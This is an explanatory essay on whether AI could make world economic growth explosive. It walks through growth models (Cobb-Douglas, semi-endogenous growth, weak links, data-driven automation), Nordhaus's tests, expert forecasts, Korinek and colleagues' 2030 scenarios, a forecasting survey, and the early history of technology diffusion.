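Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at a rise in GWP of more than 30% a year to help Open Philanthropy work out when transformative AI might arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had described transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. If economics ruled out such growth before 2100, it would also rule out her forecasts.

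Growth of 30% a year would also continue a rough historical sequence of tenfold increases. By Davidson's estimates, world growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and more than 150 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The exact figure is still arbitrary, since nothing in the models changes at 30%, and growth of 25% would transform society about as much. But 30% is far outside the normal range. Even China, which could adopt technology other countries had already developed, never sustained more than about 10%. Using world output also excludes local windfalls, such as the new oil fields that raised Guyana's output by more than half in 2022.

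Growth models mainly show whether growth would accelerate, so it takes a further calculation to find out whether and when it would pass 30%.

### The production function

A production function is a formula for the output that an economy gets from its inputs. The most common one, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how much capital matters. In competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which was about 30% for most of the last 50 years and has recently been nearer 40%.

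If α is 1/3, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%. Raising output by another 26% means doubling capital again, which takes twice as many new machines as the first doubling. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. A company that gives every employee a laptop will probably produce more, but giving each of them a second or third will hardly help.

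Diminishing returns prevent an economy from growing for ever just by saving. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

dK/dt = sY − δK

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output (s) and 5% of its capital wears out each year (δ). With fixed labour and technology, wear and tear rises in proportion to capital, while output rises more slowly. Growth stops once capital is worth five years' output, because all investment then goes into replacing what wears out. Lasting growth has to come from more labour or better technology.

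### Ideas that become harder to find

The economist Charles I. Jones proposed in 1995 that technology improves according to

dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β)

where R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is positive, ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, cR^λ/A^β. This rate falls over time if R stays the same. To keep it constant, research must keep growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research does.

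Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Davidson reports their estimate, based on about 80 years of American data, as an exponent on A of −2.1 if λ is 1. This makes β equal to 3.1 and λ/β slightly less than 1/3. For technology to grow by 1% a year, research must therefore grow by about 3.1% a year. If a country permanently doubled its number of researchers, technology would at first improve twice as fast. The growth rate would then gradually return to its previous level, leaving technology about 25% better than it would have been without the increase.

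Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The model explains technological progress as the result of research, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) write in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that a one-time increase in research raises the long-run level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate.

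The theory implies slower growth in future both because of slower population growth and because neither the share of people who work in research nor the level of education can rise for ever. Davidson cites a study by John Fernald and Jones, which attributes 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people who work in research and 20% to better education.

### The condition for acceleration

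Suppose that labour is fixed and that people spend a constant share of output on research. If L is set to 1, output is AK^α. Now suppose that output grows at a steady rate g. Capital will also grow at g, because investment is a constant share of output, and this adds αg to output growth. Technology must supply the rest, (1 − α)g. But research that grows at g can only make technology grow at (λ/β)g. If that is less than technology needs to supply, growth slows. If it is more, growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration is therefore

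α + λ/β > 1

With α = 1/3 and λ/β = 1/3, the sum is 2/3, so growth slows. For output to grow by 3% a year, technology would have to improve by 2%, but research growing at 3% would improve it by only 1%. A growing workforce can make up the difference. In this example, if the workforce grows by 1% a year, output can grow at a steady 2%.

The same sum describes several kinds of economy if α is the combined share of all the inputs that grow with output.

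| Economy | Share of inputs that grow with output | λ/β | Sum | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labour, capital accumulates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | Falls |
| Population grows with output, land has a 10% share | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1.23 | Rises |
| Capital does all the work | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 | Rises |
| Capital does all the work, no new ideas | 1 | 0 | 1 | Constant |

The second row matches Kremer's account of growth before families in rich countries became smaller. If AI did all the work, labour would again grow with output, since people could spend the extra output on more machines. This result depends little on how fast ideas become harder to find. When λ is 1, growth would accelerate for any β below 10, even if land had a 10% share.

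A sum of exactly 1 gives steady growth, but there is little reason to expect that value. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, said of a similar model that you would have to believe in "the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Davidson therefore prefers to explain the last century's steady growth by the growing number of researchers. Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) offers another explanation, in which new firms spread research more thinly, which stops growth from accelerating. Davidson doubts it, partly because in Peretto's model a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time.

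When λ is 1, the condition leads straight back to the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r. Each year's research then adds to A^β an amount proportional to output, just as investment adds to capital. Leaving out depreciation, A^β and K eventually grow in proportion, so A is proportional to K^(1/β) and

dK/dt is proportional to K^(α + 1/β)

The exponent r is therefore α + 1/β. If β = 3 and capital replaces all labor (α = 1), r is 4/3 and growth has a vertical asymptote.

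That does not make growth explosive straight away. Suppose the capital stock starts by growing 7.5% a year. With r = 4/3, its growth rate passes 30% after 30 years, and it reaches the asymptote ten years later. With r = 1.05, the growth rate takes 200 years to pass 30%. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* likewise says that in economies close to the threshold, the effects on output may take many decades to appear.

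### How firm the parameters are

The value of 1/3 for λ/β is slightly too high. Bloom and colleagues estimated the amount of effective research, while the derivation above treats research as spending, which grows faster than the number of researchers when their pay rises. For a model in which research is a share of output, Davidson uses an exponent of −3, so β is 4 and λ/β is 1/4. Capital's share would then have to exceed 75% for growth to accelerate. In another of Davidson's models, capital and researchers produce ideas directly, and capital's share must exceed 75% in both goods production and research. The share is now near 40%, and Davidson thinks current trends are unlikely to raise it above 75% within a couple of decades but could by 2100.

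Other data give very different estimates. Jones used 10,000 years of population and income figures to estimate the exponent on A at 0.5, which makes β 0.5 and λ/β 2. By that estimate, growth should be accelerating now, even without AI. Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for over a century, which suggests that estimates from ancient data do not apply to modern research. For computer hardware, Bloom and colleagues found an exponent of 0.8, so ideas are getting harder to find much more slowly there than in the economy as a whole.

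One objection to all such models is that large countries have more researchers but do not generally grow faster than small ones. Jones replies that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from Belgians' ideas. Because countries share ideas, the equations apply to the whole world or to regions that have no contact with each other, like the few that Kremer compared.

### Full automation

If machines can do everything workers do, capital no longer has diminishing returns. Someone who doubles the number of factories and also the number of robots in them doubles output. The production function becomes Y = AK, where A is now the output per unit of capital, and dividing the equation for investment by K gives

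growth rate = sA − δ

Suppose people invest 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 25% × 0.5 − 5% = 7.5% a year and doubles in under ten years. That is more than twice today's rate, but it is constant and only a quarter of Davidson's 30% threshold. To pass that threshold with the same investment rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than $1.40 a year. Investing more would also raise growth, which is why the robot factories described earlier could double in about a year if they reinvested all their output.

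Adding new ideas produces what *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) calls growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, or singular growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion if technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model. If A rises by 2% a year in the example above, output growth starts at 9.5% a year, including 2 percentage points directly from better technology, and passes 30% after about 49 years.

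Full automation of research can give a Type II explosion even if people still make all the goods. Capital then produces ideas according to dA/dt = KA^φ, where φ = 1 − β, and ideas raise the output that pays for more capital. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above 0. If φ is below 0, the growth rate falls over time even though machines do all the research. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ for the whole economy is −2.1, which is clearly in the second case.

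Davidson still expects full automation of research to lead to explosive growth, mainly because finding ways to automate a task is itself research. Machines that did all the research could go on to automate goods production, and growth would then accelerate whatever the value of φ. This is plausible, but it depends on research being able to automate every important job.

Some of the explosions do not need complete automation. If goods and ideas both have Cobb–Douglas production functions, and machines do a share α of the tasks in goods production and a share a of those in research, Aghion and colleagues find a Type II explosion when

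a / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

With a, α and φ all equal to 1/2, the left side is 2 and growth explodes. If φ is −2.1 instead, the left side is only 0.32. The Cobb–Douglas formula also makes it easy to replace workers, because enough output from the automated tasks can make up for any shortage in the others.

### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can make up for another. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of one good makes people buy only about 0.5% more of it relative to other goods, so they spend a smaller share on it. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, spending shares stay the same. Above 1, people spend a larger share on whatever becomes cheaper.

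Imagine an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, each producing 1 unit. Machines take over one group, and its output rises to x. The people in the other group go on producing 1 unit. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/1)

| Output of the automated tasks, x | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 1 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
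| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, total output can at most double, however productive the machines become. If the displaced workers can all move to the other tasks and double output there, the limit rises to four times the starting level. If they don't move and output from the automated tasks grows by 30% a year, total output grows by 13% in the first year but only 2% in the tenth.

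Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. The pattern is also known as Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy. In the example, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from half at first to 9% when x is 10 and 1% when x is 100. Machines greatly raised productivity in farming, for instance, but people can eat only so much, so farming's share of the economy fell and further improvements now add little to total growth.

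This helps explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explosive. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Growth settles at a steady 2%, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do approaches zero. Faster automation would raise the growth rate, but without better machines, growth could not stay above the rate for full automation, which was 7.5% in the earlier example.

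Weak links can limit research too. If a scientist must still run an experiment or choose which hypothesis to test, faster calculation helps only up to a point. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will take longer to arrive.

Davidson accepts that a single essential unautomated task could prevent growth from rising without limit, but argues that growth might still become explosive for a time. The task may at first be such a small part of the economy that it takes decades to become a constraint. If the last human job were caring for others, for example, factories and laboratories could grow very fast until care took up most of people's spending. Companies might also reorganise their work to avoid the task. Davidson adds that growth can keep accelerating without full automation if machines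 keep improving and take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

The elasticity is poorly known. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Aghion and colleagues consider a value below 1 more natural for research. If the elasticity were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating capital could produce explosive growth without any new automation. The economy's steady past growth therefore supports an elasticity below 1, though it can't show whether people will always be needed for some tasks.

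### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics might show early signs of an explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for such signs in American data and considered two routes to very fast growth. On the demand side, consumers would have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper, so that the fastest-growing sector came to dominate the economy. On the supply side, companies would have to be able to replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software, easily enough that labor did not limit growth. Both routes require an elasticity of substitution above 1, between information goods and other goods in the first case and between information capital and labor in the second.

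*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes Nordhaus's simulation of the supply side. In the simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation stays the same. This happens because only the machines improve, and they do more and more of the work.

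Such an economy should show faster productivity growth and a capital share rising towards 100%. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes that productivity growth has been slowing. Nordhaus also looked at wages and at the price and quantity of capital. According to Davidson, five of the seven tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that extending them would put it around 2100. Data on information technology alone were slightly more favourable but still gave no sign of an explosion within a few decades.

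The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off explosive growth by 2014, when the data end. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the data predate today's language models and nobody knows how many years ahead the signs of explosive growth would appear in national statistics.

### A singularity driven by data

In Nordhaus's supply-side model, growth accelerates only if capital can easily replace labour across the economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model that reaches a singularity without that assumption. In this model, machines can attempt every task, but they do each one badly until they have data from it. Carrying out tasks produces data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. This leads to more output and more data. For example, a self-driving car company uses driving records to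 improve its cars, and better cars drive more miles, which produces more records.

If the amount of capital is fixed, this process is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is proportional to 1/t and is 10% after ten years, it reaches 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. Many tasks stay with people because machines are still too expensive or inefficient to do them.

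However, Farboodi and colleagues prove that if people can invest in more capital, growth becomes infinite in finite time. This holds even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, and capital wears out quickly. Data never wear out in the model, so machines keep improving at old tasks while they spread to new ones. Labour and capital are perfect substitutes within each task, which eventually matters more than the difficulty of replacing one task with another.

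The proof shows that weak links slow growth permanently only if they stay unautomated. The model assumes that machines can learn every task, so the proof does not show that they will. Some tasks produce little useful data, and customers may prefer a human nurse or priest however well a machine performs. Old data can also become less useful when products, laws or habits change. If even one essential task stayed unautomated for such reasons, the ceiling in the weak-link example would apply again.

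## Whether AI will raise growth to double digits

In growth models, AI can raise growth to 10% a year or more if machines take over enough of the work. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept this but consider such growth extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, at least twice the present rate.

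They advise forecasters to think about levels of output before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Calculating the level is a good check on a careless forecast, but a startling total does not show which step in the argument for fast growth is wrong.

### Who predicts what

The highest forecasts come from people who work in AI. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year,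 though it could also mean a doubling every few years.

The economist Tom Cunningham has compiled growth forecasts for 2025–2035. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* reports that economists in his collection tend to forecast lower growth and technologists higher growth. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, is the best-known sceptic. The newsletter article *AI's phony war?* reports his estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

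*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists, AI experts and others forecast growth both with and without assuming rapid AI progress.

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Addition to yearly productivity growth over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Median economist in the survey | 2025–26 | US GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year |
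| Same, if AI progress is rapid | 2025–26 | US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | GDP growth in advanced economies, next 10–15 years | 4–5% a year |
| Amodei | 2026 | Growth that AI could bring | 10–15% a year |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Growth possible in the coming decade | 30% a year or more |

Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ from the surveyed economists partly because they describe what could happen, while each economist gave the value they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

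### The premises

The argument for double-digit growth has five premises: AI becomes able to do most tasks; firms soon use it for them; people keep spending a large share of their money on what AI produces; investment and demand keep up with the growing capacity; and automated research raises productivity throughout the economy.

Moll and Imas combine ability and use into a single assumption, that automation is fast across the whole economy, and add another, that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. They think all five of their assumptions must hold. These assumptions are not independent, because an AI good enough to automate most office work would probably also speed up research and attract investment. So if each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would probably be higher than the 17% implied by independence.

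In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, but acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or failures to control AI could prevent it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this review and Davidson's earlier report useful thought experiments with limited methods. Even odds by 2100 are compatible with Moll and Imas's forecast, which covers only the next 10 to 15 years.

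### Ability and use

Acemoglu expects AI to learn easy tasks quickly but to struggle with hard ones, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, are those where success depends on a lot of context and is difficult to verify. He argues that AI can only imitate average human behaviour when there is no clear measure of success. He thinks AI will affect tasks that make up at most 5% of output, and that workers will move from the easy tasks to the hard ones.

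AI might learn hard tasks and still spread slowly. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, a poll of leading economists, Acemoglu commented that companies need time to perfect applications and adopt them in complex organisations.

A common reply is that growth could rise sharply long before AI can do everything. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this with *GATE* (2025), a model that links computing power and better algorithms to automation, investment and output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of them.

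These results depend heavily on how fast automation happens. Suppose that automating a group of tasks eventually raises output by 50%. This adds about 14 percentage points to annual growth if it takes three years, but only about 1.4 if it takes thirty. In both cases the extra growth ends when the automation is complete, unless machines keep improving or take over more tasks.

Past automation gives little reason to expect a large and lasting rise in growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. At a gap of 3 points, moving tasks worth 30% of spending from people to machines would add about 0.9 points to yearly growth. Growth would stay in double digits only if new machines improved much faster than past ones or took over far more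 of the work.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues put numbers on AI's ability and use in a paper that describes three paths for the US economy up to 2030, without giving their probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, although Korinek and colleagues state that the views are their own.

The model divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers and employ 62% of workers. It does not directly affect the other occupations, such as building and caring. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity across the economy by

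s × m × d × a

where s is labour's share of income (60%), m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the fraction of that work actually done with AI, and a is the productivity gain on that work, measured as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
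| Fraction of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth in the model would be 2%, labour's share 60% and unemployment 3.8%. Growth in the substantial scenario exceeds the fastest growth of the 1990s technology boom, 4.7% in 1999. It is also close to the 5.3% implied by the median respondent's answers when Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030.

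The formula helps explain the disagreement with Acemoglu. In the modest scenario, it gives a productivity gain of 0.7%, the same as his estimate for a whole decade. In the extreme scenario, it gives about 14%, twenty times as much, because AI does work worth 18% of output and more than doubles productivity on that work. Acemoglu's figures imply an average saving of about 14% on tasks worth 5% of output.

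All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI does about 1.4% of all work in the model. To reach 30% by the start of 2030, that share would have to double every nine or ten months. The modest scenario needs only a threefold rise. Automating cognitive work could not sustain 15% growth for long, because such work makes up only 62% of the total and AI would already be doing about half of it. But the model leaves out robots, which could extend automation to the rest.

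Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside economists disagreed about its scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Spending on what machines make

GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending. This is why the use of light in Britain, despite its rapid rise, added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth in the 20th century. If one part of an economy grows by 30% a year and the rest by 2%, the fast part must account for 29% of spending to bring total growth to 10%.

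That share may not last, because of the weak-link problem from the growth models. When a good's price collapses, it can take up less and less of people's spending. Moll and Imas expect people to spend heavily on things AI does not fully automate, including messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and relational goods, where buyers care who provides them.

So far, spending on AI has risen quickly while its price has fallen. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year and AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year. These figures imply that the price of a unit of AI output fell by almost 90% a year.

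This is evidence against the idea that spending on AI must already be shrinking as AI gets cheaper. It is weaker evidence about the future, partly because the total includes companies' spending on research and training new models in the hope of later sales. Spending on AI could also rise while spending on the services it makes cheaper falls. If a law firm paid an AI company $1,000 for work that used to cost $50,000 in salaries, AI revenue would rise, but legal services could become a smaller part of the economy.

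### Buyers and investment

Workers are also customers, so automation could remove the buyers that a growing economy needs. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that full automation would eventually cause an economy based on mass-market production to decline.

This argument leaves out the owners of capital, who receive nearly all of the extra income in the extreme scenario. Wages in cognitive occupations fall, but rising pay elsewhere makes up for it, and total labour income ends up 0.5% higher than without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher. Workers as a group can therefore buy as much as before, and demand for the extra output depends on what the owners of capital do with their gains. They can spend the money or invest it in more machines, but they will invest only if they expect someone to buy the output. Taxes and transfers could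 also move income to people who would spend it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of 9% of GDP would be enough to restore the income of cognitive workers. Their model cannot show whether lost jobs would reduce demand and so destroy more jobs, because it leaves out that possibility.

The model's results depend heavily on how much more capital investors supply when returns rise. In the main version, a 1% rise in the return on capital leads investors to supply 3% more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is then 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. If investors supply only 1% more, GDP is 21% higher and the average wage is 9% lower. Korinek and colleagues chose the fairly high value of 3% because companies can build data centres within a year or two and raise money for them around the world.

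Investment is the premise with the most evidence behind it. In 2026 the BIS, an international bank that serves central banks, described the effects of AI investment on demand as large and already observable, but the effects on productivity as uncertain. Wachter assumes that the last dollar companies invest in AI will just earn back its cost, and calculates that productivity must then rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a more moderate estimate, based on AI companies' plans, that AI will add 5 percentage points to growth. The brief warns that this estimate relies on strong assumptions about market power and the chance of a boom. Such calculations infer growth from what investors expect, so they will be wrong if the investors are wrong.

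Moll and Imas's assumption about cyber incidents is stricter than it needs to be. If attacks destroyed 3% of output every year, output would be lower, but after the first year it would grow as fast as before. Attacks would keep growth lower for long only if the share they destroyed kept rising, or if fear of them stopped firms from using AI.

### Automated research

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds almost nothing to growth. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. AI enlarges the economy and therefore the research budget, but a budget about 30% larger raises the growth rate of ideas by at most 30%, from 1.67% a year to about 2%.

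The result depends on the model's assumptions that physical tasks, such as running experiments, remain a bottleneck in research and that new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate a probable lower bound. They include any benefit from AI improving itself in the assumed productivity gain, a, instead of calculating it from research.

The same equations imply that for new ideas alone to raise GDP growth to 10% a year, effective research would have to jump almost sixfold and then grow by about 28% a year, because ideas become harder to find. That is far beyond what human researchers could achieve, but AI output has recently grown much faster. If AI could do all the work of research, 28% growth would not be demanding, but weak links such as slow experiments could keep research growth well below that rate. Measurements of how much AI now speeds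 up AI research are relevant, but they do not cover chemistry laboratories or drug trials.

Research is also less essential to a short burst of growth than Moll and Imas's list implies, because growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15% almost without it. Nearly all of that growth comes from automating existing work and investing in more capital. In an October 2026 lecture, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the scenario and also predicted that AI would speed up science as a whole, Asianet Newsable reports. Faster science would add to the growth in the scenario.

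### Abilities or economic effects

Two people may both forecast 3% growth, one because they expect weak AI and the other because they expect firms to adopt very capable AI slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, separated these beliefs. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

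They estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid case, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It can also do years of research in months or days. Economists gave this case a 14% chance on average.

Without any assumption about AI progress, the groups' median forecasts of growth for 2025–2029 were between 2.4% and 2.5% a year. Their forecasts for 2045–2049 if AI progress was rapid differed more, with medians of 3.5% for economists, 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. Respondents also gave a high figure that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The median for this figure was 7.0% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts, so typical members of both groups thought double-digit growth unlikely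 even with extremely capable AI.

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about the pace of AI progress, which Cunningham had argued was the main source of disagreement. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the range of published estimates largely to different assumptions about AI's abilities. It points out that most economists do not expect AI as general as human intelligence, and that the low estimates consider only recent models.

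Both explanations can be right, because they concern different evidence. Published estimates differ partly because they often describe different kinds of AI. The researchers asked every survey respondent about the same AI and still found wide disagreement. The survey is therefore the better test of how much the economic premises matter, but few of the 4,866 experts contacted took part. Respondents who found the rapid case hard to believe may also have pictured a weaker AI.

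More capable AI may therefore not lead economists and people in AI to agree. Economists in the survey justified their forecasts with historical growth rates, slow adoption and an ageing population. Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI may extrapolate from the rapid change around them to the rest of the economy. Both groups are reasoning from what they know best, and an impressive new model would not show whose experience better predicts what will happen in hospitals or on building sites.

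### What would count as evidence by 2030

Moll has bet money on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless US GDP per person grows by 15% or more in any single year up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if it does. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not be enough.

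Moll's side has staked $240,000 against $60,000 from MacAskill's side. At these odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, so MacAskill's side need not think it likely. Their threshold may be higher, since extra money would matter less to them in a country that was suddenly much richer. Moll could win even if growth reaches double digits, because it could peak at 12% or first pass 15% in 2036, after the bet ends.

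National statistics will give earlier evidence. The table uses the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues as reference points for the start of 2030.

| Observation in the United States | Would support double-digit growth | Would support slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Above 5% and still rising | Near 2–2.5% |
| Productivity growth (1% without AI) | Well above 2% and rising towards 7% | Near 1.2% |
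| Work done with AI | Approaching 30% | Near 4% |
| Labour's share of income | Falling towards 45% | Near 59% |

Slow growth up to the end of 2027 would be weak evidence about which of the three scenarios is right, because they hardly differ until then. Fast GDP growth could also mislead, since building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody finds a productive use for them. Productivity is a better guide, though official figures may miss some of the benefits of AI, as they did with lighting.

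*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) proposes two further measures: the share of income paid to owners of AI capital, and the change in that capital's rental price. If the income share kept rising as the rental price fell, that would be evidence against the worry that AI's share of the economy will shrink as AI gets cheaper. Both are hard to estimate, partly because companies increasingly rent AI through cloud services, which national accounts can misclassify.

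Growth of about 5% in 2029 would be the hardest result to interpret, because it would fit both Moll and Imas's baseline and the early part of a rise to 15%. To tell these apart, observers would need to know whether firms were still rapidly giving AI more work or had already handed over the easiest tasks.

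## Diffusion: the delay between an invention and its effects

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. Steam power and electricity each took decades to spread, and neither raised national productivity much until long after engineers had shown that it worked. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to this history.

### The S-shaped curve

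The number of users usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches found this pattern in the American Midwest, where farmers were switching to hybrid corn. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the equation that economists usually fit to such data, the logistic curve. With simpler symbols, it is

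Y = c / (1 + e^−(b + rt))

where Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, c is the ceiling that the share approaches, r sets the speed and b fixes the date. The growth rate of Y is r(1 − Y/c). While Y is far below the ceiling, the growth rate is almost exactly r, so the curve looks exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to r/2, but more people adopt the technology each year than at any other time.

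In the table, 1% of potential users have the technology in year 0, and r is 0.5.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 8 | 55% | 36% | 26% |
| 10 | 148% | 60% | 38% |
| 12 | 403% | 80% | 45% |

After four years the curves are still within one percentage point of each other. Early figures therefore say little about where adoption will stop.

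The S shape of an adoption curve doesn't show why people wait, either, because two different groups of models can produce it. In one, a technology spreads like an epidemic because people learn about it from those who already use it. In the other, firms differ in size and skills, so the technology becomes profitable for some of them years before others.

The logistic curve also measures only how many people have adopted a technology, not how much they use it. A home with one electric bulb counts the same as a home with electric heating. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic pattern disappears once the amount of use is included.

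### Steam

Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement, come into wide use for many purposes, and work best with other inventions, some of which nobody has made yet. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that economists have applied the term to too many things, from lasers to flexible manufacturing. The definition still helps explain long delays, because the improvements and the other inventions take time.

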